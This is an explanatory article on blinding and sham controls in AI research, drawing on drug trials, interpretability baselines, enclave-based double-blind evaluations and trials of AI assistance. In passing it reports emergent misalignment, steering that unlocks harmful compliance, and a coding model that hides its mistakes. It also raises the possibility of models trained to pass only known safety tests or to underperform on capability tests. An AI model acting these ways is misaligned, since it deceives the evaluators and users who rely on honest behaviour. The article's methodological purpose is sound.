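To check whether blinding held, researchers ask people to guess their treatment. The protocol in *A randomized sham‐controlled study of pulmonary vein isolation in symptomatic atrial fibrillation* offers patients three answers (the real procedure, the placebo or "don't know") and asks how sure they are on a scale from 1 to 5. Bang's blinding index, one common summary, is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by everyone who answered. These are the guesses in the second MDMA trial:

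| Group | Right | Wrong | Couldn't tell | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDMA | 49 | 1 | 2 | (49 − 1)/52 = 0.92 |
| Placebo | 33 | 9 | 2 | (33 − 9)/44 = 0.55 |

An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and 0 means right and wrong guesses were equally common. Researchers have to calculate it separately for each group. If all the patients in a trial believe they got the real treatment, the index is 1 in the treatment group and −1 in the control group, but the blinding has held, because nobody's guess depends on what they received.

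Some trials use a different index, in which higher values mean better blinding rather than worse. In SYMPLICITY HTN-3, a score of 0 meant that all the patients had guessed their treatment correctly, and a score of 1 meant that none of them knew. The investigators counted any score above 0.5 as successful blinding.

A high index at the end of a trial is ambiguous, because patients whose pain has gone may guess from their relief that they got the stent. ORBITA-2 therefore measured the index twice. Before patients went home, when few could have noticed any benefit, it was 0.01 in the stent group and −0.09 in the sham group. After twelve weeks it was 0.19 and 0.24. The headphones and sedation had evidently concealed which procedure patients received, and patients probably learned something from their symptoms later. This makes it less likely that their guesses explain the whole difference in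 reported angina between the groups, though the guesses may still have had some influence.

The graders' guesses in the flattery experiment are ambiguous in the same way, because the graders may recognise the new model's curt style or only notice that it flatters less. To tell which, the researcher can mix in answers to questions that leave no room for flattery, such as how to convert miles to kilometres. If the graders guess correctly 65% of the time on the flattery prompts but only 50% of the time on the plain ones, they are probably responding to the flattery. If they reach 65% on both, they are recognising the style.

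### What a sham holds constant

Besides blinding patients, a sham holds everything constant except the supposedly active part of the treatment. ORBITA's sham patients also had the hospital visit, the sedation, the tube in the artery and the new prescriptions. The two groups differed only in the stent, so researchers could attribute any difference in their angina to the stent or to chance.

An inert baseline is useful even when the subject is a language model with no expectations about the treatment, because an alignment method usually changes several things about a model at once, and its builder credits only one of them for the improvement.

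Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have started to use shams in this way. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it may rise for several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, which is a pattern across the whole list.

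A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates a list of activations, x, as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the SAE has learned, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. In the standard version, training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the z's. The penalty pushes most of the z's to zero, so only a few directions account for any one token. An SAE learns many directions, perhaps 73,728 for a model whose lists contain 2,304 numbers. If the method works, a researcher could look for the direction that becomes active when a model is about to flatter someone.

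Researchers have no list of the true concepts to check against, so they score SAEs indirectly. In a common test, a language model reads passages in which a direction is active and writes an explanation, such as "words about courts". A language model then uses that explanation to predict where the direction is active in other passages. If the predictions are accurate, the explanation fits, and researchers have often taken a high average score as a sign that the SAE found something meaningful.

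### Scoring a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested such metrics with a sham control. They copied the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced everything the copies had learned with random numbers. One version kept the learned embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on both the real and random models and scored 100 directions from each SAE.

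In many settings the scores were similar. The random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the curves overlapped.

Heap and his co-authors also included a control that they expected to fail. They fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test doesn't give high scores to everything. It also suggests that the random models still represented each word consistently. A random network turns the word "judge" into much the same numbers whenever it appears, and a direction that responds to "judge" is easy to explain whether or not the network has learned anything about courts.

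Another measurement supports this, showing a difference between the trained and random models that the usual scores did not reflect. Directions in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas.

The random networks were not completely inert. Heap and his co-authors point out that a random network at least preserves structure that was already in the text, and the SAEs may have described that structure correctly. Their comparison therefore shows that a good score is no evidence of learned computation, but not that the explanations were wrong.

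Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and put the randomness into the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines. The Frozen Decoder keeps the directions fixed at random and learns only when to use them. The Frozen Encoder does the opposite, fixing at random the patterns that make each direction active. The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but not far from its random starting point. Their headline comparisons are:

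| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanations that predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A score of 0.90 for explanations sounds impressive until one learns that a largely random SAE gets 0.87.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less of a sham than its name implies, though. Korznikov and his co-authors let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting position stays at or above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so a turn of that size could raise a direction's similarity to a real concept from about 0 to about 0.6. This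 baseline is more like a low dose of the drug than a placebo, and its good scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than those of the two fully frozen baselines.

Korznikov and his co-authors also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They generated 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 into each example, using some much more often than others. Four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. The artificial data were probably harder than real activations, since 20 directions at a time is a lot for 100 dimensions. But the test shows directly that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without finding the directions that make them up, whereas the random baselines can only show that the scores wouldn't reveal such a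 failure.

### Shams for alignment methods

To design a sham, a researcher has to say which part of her method is supposed to work, then build a version without it that is otherwise as similar as possible. Here are shams for three common sorts of method:

| Method | Sham | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of good behaviour | Training on neutral examples for the same number of steps | The amount of training, and the length and format of the examples |
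| Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes | Adding a random direction of the same size | How hard the activations are pushed |
| An extra instruction in the prompt | Irrelevant text of the same length in the same place | The length and layout of the prompt |

Alignment researchers already use controls similar to sham surgery. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on secure code did not, so coding practice alone was not the cause. Other models were trained on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a security class. These models also stayed well behaved, so the insecure code was not enough to cause the change, which seemed to depend on the apparent intention behind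 the code. A comparison with a model that had none of this training could not have separated these explanations.

Models often answer better after writing out their reasoning, possibly only because the extra text gives them more computation before they answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing a model's written reasoning with a row of dots of equal length. The dots provided the computation without the reasoning, and they didn't improve the answers.

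A worked example shows how to read the results. A coding model hides its own mistakes from users in 40% of test tasks. A researcher trains it on 2,000 examples of a model admitting to errors, and the rate falls to 22%. She then trains another copy of the original on 2,000 examples about cookery, with the same length, the same number of steps and the same settings. (The figures are invented.)

| Model | Hides its mistakes |
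|---|---|
| Original | 40% |
| Trained on cookery (sham) | 30% |
| Trained on admitting errors (method) | 22% |

Her method reduced the problem by 18 percentage points, but 10 of those came from training the model on anything at all, perhaps because any further training weakens the habit. Only the other 8 points are specific to the examples about admitting errors, and they are the evidence for her theory of why the method works.

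A company that only wants fewer hidden mistakes may not care why the method works, since it gets all 18 points either way. But it might find a cheaper way to get the first 10. It also has less reason to expect the method to work on its next model, because an effect of training in general may depend on how fragile the habit was in this one.

She needs more than one run of each kind. If models trained with different seeds vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between a single pair of runs has a standard deviation of about 7, and a gap of 8 points could easily arise by chance. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, and chance would hardly ever produce a gap of 8.

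The researcher also needs the original model as a third, untreated group. ORBITA had no such group, so nobody can tell why its sham patients improved by 11.8 seconds. It may have been a placebo effect or, as Byrne argues, a low starting score returning to normal. An untreated group is awkward in medicine because its patients can't be blinded, but an AI researcher can add one with little effort.

### No sham is certainly inert

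Training a model on 2,000 examples about cookery may not be an inert baseline in the way that a sugar pill is in an eczema trial. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that training a model on ordinary, harmless examples can make it more willing to answer dangerous requests. The extra training seems to undo some of what the model had learned about refusing.

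A harmful sham makes the method look more effective than it is. If the cookery training had raised the rate of hidden mistakes to 48%, the method would look 26 points better than the sham, although it was only 18 points better than doing nothing. Conversely, if the cookery examples include a cook who admits to burning the sauce, the sham contains a little of the active ingredient, and the 8-point difference understates the method's effect.

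Random directions are imperfect baselines too. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), which shares several authors with *Sanity Checks*, reported that steering a model in a random direction can make it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Strong steering can also turn a model's answers into nonsense, which may contain fewer lies without the model being more honest. A researcher who steers a model towards honesty should therefore check that its answers still make sense, and compare her direction with a hundred random ones instead of one. She could also compare it with meaningful but irrelevant directions, such as one that makes the model write more formally, since a random direction may push the activations outside their normal range.

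Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models that could solve certain problems with the help of a row of dots but not without it. Dots may be inert for one model and useful to another, so a researcher can't assume a sham will be inert in her experiment because it was inert in someone else's.

A researcher also cannot assume that her sham effect will be the same size as someone else's. *The effect of catheter-based sham renal denervation in hypertension* lists the falls in clinic blood pressure after sham denervation in seven trials, which range from 2.6 mm Hg to 11.7 mm Hg in SYMPLICITY HTN-3 and average 5.7 mm Hg. If SYMPLICITY HTN-3 had had no sham group and its investigators had subtracted that average instead, they would have credited the procedure with a benefit of 8.4 mm Hg, when the comparison with the sham showed only 2.4 mm Hg.

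The best protection is to use two or three shams with different weaknesses. The researcher with the coding model could train one copy on cookery, another on ordinary programming questions, and a third on her own examples with the admissions of error cut out. If the method beats them by 8, 7 and 9 points, the choice of sham hardly matters. If it beats the first by 8 and the third by 1, most of the benefit probably came from something in her examples other than the admissions, such as their careful tone, and she should identify it before she publishes.

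A sham can also restore blinding. If her method makes the model apologise a lot, graders will soon learn to recognise the treated model, as patients in MDMA trials recognise the drug. She could add apologies to the cookery examples so that the sham model apologises just as often. This would make the sham an active placebo, which reproduces the side effect without the treatment. But if apologising is part of how the model learns to admit its mistakes, the sham will contain some of the treatment.

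## Blind testing in machine learning

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and four other organisations announced what they called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google couldn't see their questions. The name doesn't match clinical usage, because the test had no treatment groups or hidden assignment, and the people who graded the answers knew which model had written them.

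"Double-blind" here means that each side kept a secret from the other. This guards against models learning the test, a problem that drug trials don't have. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to a student peeking at the exam questions. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet, where people post test questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report, cite strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and a finding that leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

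*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knows the test questions could deliberately train a model to behave safely only on those questions, or to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Either would be worse than an inflated maths score, because people might then release a dangerous model.

### Hidden test sets and unpublished answers

The simplest defence is a hidden test set. An organiser keeps the questions or the answers private, tests each model and reports only a score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which offers developers voluntary tests on data they haven't seen.

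Scores can still reveal information about a hidden test. In 2015 a team at the Chinese company Baidu entered a photograph-labelling contest that allowed two submissions a week. The team used extra accounts to make about 200 submissions in six months, and the organisers barred it for a year. Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, compared with Google's 4.82%. If 200 equally good programs each labelled the 100,000 test photographs, and their mistakes were unrelated, the luckiest would look almost 0.2 percentage points better than it was. Versions of one program tend to make the same mistakes, so luck probably mattered less than that. But the team could also use each score to decide what to change next.

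Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private tests also require outsiders to trust whoever runs them. Nobody else can check whether the questions are good, or whether the organiser showed them to a favoured company.

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a biology contest held every two years since 1994, avoids much of this by using questions whose answers nobody has published. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and finding a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes a laboratory has just worked out, or soon will, but has not released. They give teams only the sequence of each chain, and teams must submit their predictions before the shape is released.

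Independent assessors, who see a number instead of each team's name, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. The main score is the average of the percentages of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right position. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. It could not have memorised the answers, because they weren't public when it made its predictions.

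CASP works because a laboratory eventually supplies an answer that everyone accepts. There is no comparable source of correct answers for whether a model flattered someone.

### Anonymous voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023, hides the names of the models from the people who judge them. A user types a question, two models answer side by side, and the user votes for one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. This is closer to a blinded drug trial than the Gemini pilot is, because the site chooses the models partly at random and the user doesn't know which is which.

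The site turns the votes into ratings. If model A's rating is D points higher than model B's, the chance that a voter prefers A is, leaving out ties:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

Voters can sometimes break the blinding by asking a model who made it. The site discards votes from conversations in which a model identifies itself, but it can't discard votes from people who recognise a model's style. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify which model wrote an answer more than 95% of the time, and estimated that about a thousand dishonest votes could then change the rankings.

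Even when the voting is honest, a company can improve its standing by choosing which results to publish. According to Trask and colleagues, one developer tested 27 private versions of its models on the site and published the top scorer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Critics added that companies whose models appear more often also collect more user questions and votes, which they can use to train models that win more votes.

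The site's operators replied that any developer may submit versions for private testing, and that they don't treat one company unfairly because another submits more. Equal access would be fairer to the companies, but it wouldn't make the published ratings more accurate. If all 27 versions were equally good and the random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high.

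New votes after the release would gradually correct for that luck, but not for a version that really does please voters more because its maker has found out what they like. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place with long, cheerful answers full of emojis. The version Meta actually released came 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. The voters were blinded throughout, but the ranking was still misleading about how good the released model was.

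The site also depends on whoever happens to visit it. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, instead uses a representative sample of people for its blind comparison of models, according to VentureBeat.

### How the Gemini pilot worked

An evaluator testing a company's private model usually has to send the questions to the company's computers. The company may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. Otherwise, the company has to give the evaluator the model's weights, which are extremely valuable and may be dangerous if misused. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

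The pilot put both secrets in a secure enclave, a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the enclave's chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in memory with it, so someone who opened the machine and copied the memory would get gibberish.

The chip also proves what software is running. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a line of the software, and signs it with a key that only that chip has. An evaluator can compare the signed fingerprint with that of the software she agreed to. If they match, she can send her questions.

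Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares her prompts and her own code.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually in a rented data centre. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privileges.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If necessary, each uploads a dummy version of its model or test so that the other can check that the two sets of code work together.
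5. Both upload the real model, prompts and code in encrypted form. They can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results only to whoever the two parties agreed should get them.

Blacked-out code might copy the evaluator's prompts and send them to the developer. The design therefore lets this code use only functions from an agreed list, which can do things such as add two tables of numbers but cannot connect to a network.

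OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software. The first evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced its launch in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve held for AILuminate, a safety test by the benchmarking group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

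OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator saw the weights and that Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures. The published accounts show that the method can run, but they include no safety score.

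| Practice | Secret | Who doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | Questions or answers | Developers |
| CASP | Measured shapes | Competing teams |
| CASP | Names of the teams | Assessors |
| Chatbot Arena | Names of the models | Voters |
| Gemini pilot | Prompts and the model's answers | Google |
| Gemini pilot | Weights | Evaluators |
| Blinded drug trial | Who got which treatment | Patients, carers or assessors |

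The pilot did not guard against bias from graders' expectations. If AVERI's graders expected Gemini to be safe, or hoped to find something alarming, the enclave couldn't stop this from affecting how they graded a borderline answer.

The same equipment could help with that, though. Suppose Google wanted to compare a model with and without a new safety method. The enclave could run both versions on the same prompts, remove the names, shuffle the answers and keep the key until the graders had sent in their grades. This would hide the prompts from Google and the source of each answer from the graders, and nobody would have to trust a colleague with the key.

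### How secret was it?

An enclave is secure only if the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's owner don't work together against the user. That is usually a reasonable assumption, because the data centre's owner has little interest in the data. But in the pilot, Google owned the data centre, and AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google.

Trask and colleagues disclose the other gaps. Some of Google's code ran unchecked because rewriting Gemini's code so that the evaluators could inspect all of it, or check it against the list of permitted functions, would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it had the right fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what the enclave was running.

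AVERI still had to judge whether Google would steal the safety prompts, which an enclave is meant to make unnecessary. Theft seems very unlikely, since Google would be risking a scandal for a few prompts. Running the next test in another company's data centre would cheaply remove one of these weaknesses.

The accounts of the pilot also come from people with an interest in its success. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, according to MINT Research, but it accepts free use of some of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

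None of the seven steps checks that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does. Its enclave publishes a fingerprint of the model with its test result. The company later serves the model from another enclave, which checks that the fingerprint matches. Without such a check, a developer could submit an unusually cautious version for testing and sell a different one. Similarly, the version of Llama 4 that did well on Chatbot Arena wasn't the one Meta released.

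Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on ordinary processors because the enclaves they used didn't support the faster chips that normally run AI models. With a small Llama model, it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12.

Newer chips have largely solved this. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, though they take the figure from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and didn't measure it in the pilot. They say the main burden is now legal agreements and code review. The review will be hard to automate, since a person at each organisation has to decide what the other side's code may do.

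The enclave slows evaluators down more when they look inside the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in which Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, recorded the activations of a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave slowed this down by 33%, compared with 7% when the model ran normally. Recording activations requires far more messages between the main processor and the graphics chips, and the enclave has to encrypt them all. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the enclave, but a 33% slowdown doesn't make its product look good, and most evaluators could tolerate it.

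The test also used a model far too large for a single chip. The Gemini pilot ran on one chip, with a model that Google describes as the fastest and cheapest of its family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview to June 2025, so the model was more than a year old. Nobody has yet used this protection to test a company's newest and most capable model, where evaluators would want it most.

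Even perfect secrecy would hide only the particular prompts. Google knew the test covered weapons and self-harm, and could train a model on thousands of similar prompts. Such training is good if it makes the model safer in general, but bad if the model only learns to recognise safety tests.

### What hiding the name does for a grader

AVERI had people grade Gemini's answers. Researchers with thousands of answers to grade often use an LLM judge instead, and it needs blinding too. If the judge's input reveals that one answer came from a famous model, the judge may rate that answer more highly, as a person might.

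A researcher can measure an LLM judge's bias towards famous models as she would a human grader's, by having the judge grade the same answers twice, once with the right model names and once with the names swapped. The judge's grades may also vary at random, so she should repeat the grading without changing anything to measure that variation. Removing the names eliminates the bias, unless an answer mentions which model wrote it.

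Hiding a model's name does not prevent position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers from the same model, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. If the consistent verdicts split evenly, a researcher who always put her new model first would see it win about 62% of comparisons with an identical model. Researchers should run every comparison in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie.

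A judge may also be biased towards its own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human graders gave them, and that an early version of Claude gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher, but they had too little data to be sure of the bias. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own text 73.5% of the time with no names attached. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' bias towards it also grew.

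Anonymity can't remove a preference that comes from the text itself. The researcher should use a judge from a different company, or several judges, and check a sample of their grades against people's. She should be especially careful if she trained her new model on examples the judge wrote, because the new model may then write like the judge while the baseline doesn't, and the judge's preference for its own style would look like an effect of her method.

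Length and style also influence verdicts. Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) used a popular automated test to compare GPT-4's standard answers with those it gave when told to be brief or wordy. The brief answers won 22.9% of comparisons, and the wordy ones won 64.3%. When the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the results for answers of equal length, the win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Chatbot Arena's operators now make a similar adjustment for length and formatting, because both influence human voters too.

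Adjusting for length can overcorrect. If a method makes a model more helpful by teaching it to explain itself, some of the extra length is part of the benefit, and removing its effect makes the method look worse than it is. The researcher should report both the adjusted and unadjusted results.

These measurements come from models from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges may be less biased, so a researcher should test her own judge rather than assume it has the same biases.

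Graders have some biases that changing the labels on answers won't fix. In 2023, Tom Hosking and colleagues found that human raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers that sounded confident, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In the flattery experiment, graders who are asked which answer is better may therefore reward the behaviour the researcher is trying to remove, even if they don't know which model wrote it. She would do better to ask them whether the answer praises something the user got wrong.

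## Randomised trials of AI assistance

Some AI researchers run trials on people instead of models. They randomly decide which people can use AI, or for which tasks, and compare the results with and without it. Of all AI experiments, these follow the design of clinical trials most closely, but they measure what AI does for the people who use it, not whether an alignment method works.

They also lack a placebo, because anyone who has to work without AI knows it.

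### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the developer had made these forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

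Listing the tasks before randomisation fixed what METR was timing. This matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces, so a trial that counted lines of code or finished tasks could show a gain where there was none.

The developers completed 246 tasks. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

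The 19% comes from this model:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and the change in time is e^b − 1, so a b of about 0.17 means that tasks took 19% longer. The model includes the developers' forecasts because they predict task times well, which makes the estimate more precise. Including them also corrects for a chance imbalance, since the coin flips put slightly longer tasks in the AI group, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. Without that correction, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flips, so the assignment couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

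Nobody was blind to the treatment, and the developers timed themselves. A developer who favoured AI could have under-reported the time spent on AI tasks by a few minutes, but that would have hidden a slowdown rather than created one. Becker and colleagues also recorded the developers' screens, and the recordings support the reported times. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own times and 25% by the recordings.

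The developers knew roughly how long each task had taken, but misjudged how long it would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. If METR had only asked them how much AI helped, it would have concluded that AI made them faster.

The lack of blinding may still have affected how participants worked. Several said that being in an experiment led them to use AI more than was useful. Participants also chose the order of their tasks after randomisation, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for when they felt fresh.

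### The tasks nobody submitted

After the trial, one developer said they would be unlikely to take part again because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work. This became a serious problem in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
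| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's later estimates suggest that AI speeds developers up, where it had earlier slowed them down, but both later confidence intervals include zero, and METR called the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

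Concealing the assignments couldn't stop developers from withholding tasks. Concealment keeps a recruiter from acting on the next assignment, but these developers only needed to know that it might be "no AI", and they could avoid that risk by not submitting the task. Unlike tuberculosis patients hoping for streptomycin in the 1940s, a developer can easily get the treatment outside the trial and do the withheld task with AI the same afternoon.

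The withheld tasks are missing from both groups, so the comparison between the remaining tasks is still fair. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 4 minutes on 70 of them and 60 minutes on the other 30. If the developer submits only the 70, a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 4%, but the average saving over all 100 tasks is about 21%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI helps. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. In the first trial, they misjudged the average effect by more than 40 percentage points. They may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at estimating the overall effect, and a developer who expects a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without it is probably right that AI helps.

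Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. This is worse than withholding tasks because it makes the groups different. If developers abandon the hardest tasks in the no-AI group, the remaining ones are easier and AI looks less useful than it is. A drug trial can sometimes count a patient who drops out as a treatment failure, but that doesn't work when the outcome is completion time, because an abandoned task has none.

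METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks itself. Choosing the tasks would stop developers from withholding work, but the tasks would be less like their real jobs. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who are unwilling to work without AI might not join.

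Whatever design it chooses, METR could ask developers to list all their upcoming tasks and mark the ones they won't submit. The list would show how much of the developers' work the result covers, though it wouldn't remove the bias. Clinical trials often report how many eligible patients declined to take part for much the same reason.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in a biology trial by setting the tasks themselves and having blinded staff judge the results. AI models had begun to outscore experts on written biology tests, which raised the worry that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used harmless materials to test whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work this would involve.

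In one trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

An independent statistician assigned all the participants in one batch. The program took its random numbers from a public source at preregistered times, so nobody could keep redrawing the assignments until they looked promising. An alignment researcher could choose the seeds for her training runs in the same way.

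| Who | What they knew about the assignment |
|---|---|
| Independent statistician | Drew up the list |
| Participants | Their own group |
| Two couriers who collected samples | Which group participants were in |
| Staff who tested samples | Nothing |
| Data analysts | Nothing until they had written the analysis plan and code |

Participants labelled their samples with a secret code. Staff mixed samples from the two groups and tested them in batches, so that a sample's arrival time wouldn't reveal where it came from.

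Blinding mattered here even though machines did most of the measuring, because people decided what counted as success. After the trial ended, but before unblinding, the team cut the required amount of virus per participant to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. If the team had known which samples came from which group, it could have picked a threshold that favoured one of them.

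The team also changed its statistical test before unblinding because so few participants had succeeded. It had registered the trial before participants started but registered the full analysis plan later, while still blinded. That is later than ideal, but it follows the same principle as blind review in drug trials.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters.

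The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were nine successes in total, and blinding cannot make up for so small a number.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In an exploratory analysis across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step in 21 of 22 cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task counts against their group at every step of that task.

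### When controls use AI anyway

In a drug trial, the control group usually can't get the drug, but controls in the biology trial could easily use AI on their phones after a session. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network, blocked messaging apps, and told participants not to study the tasks outside the laboratory. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

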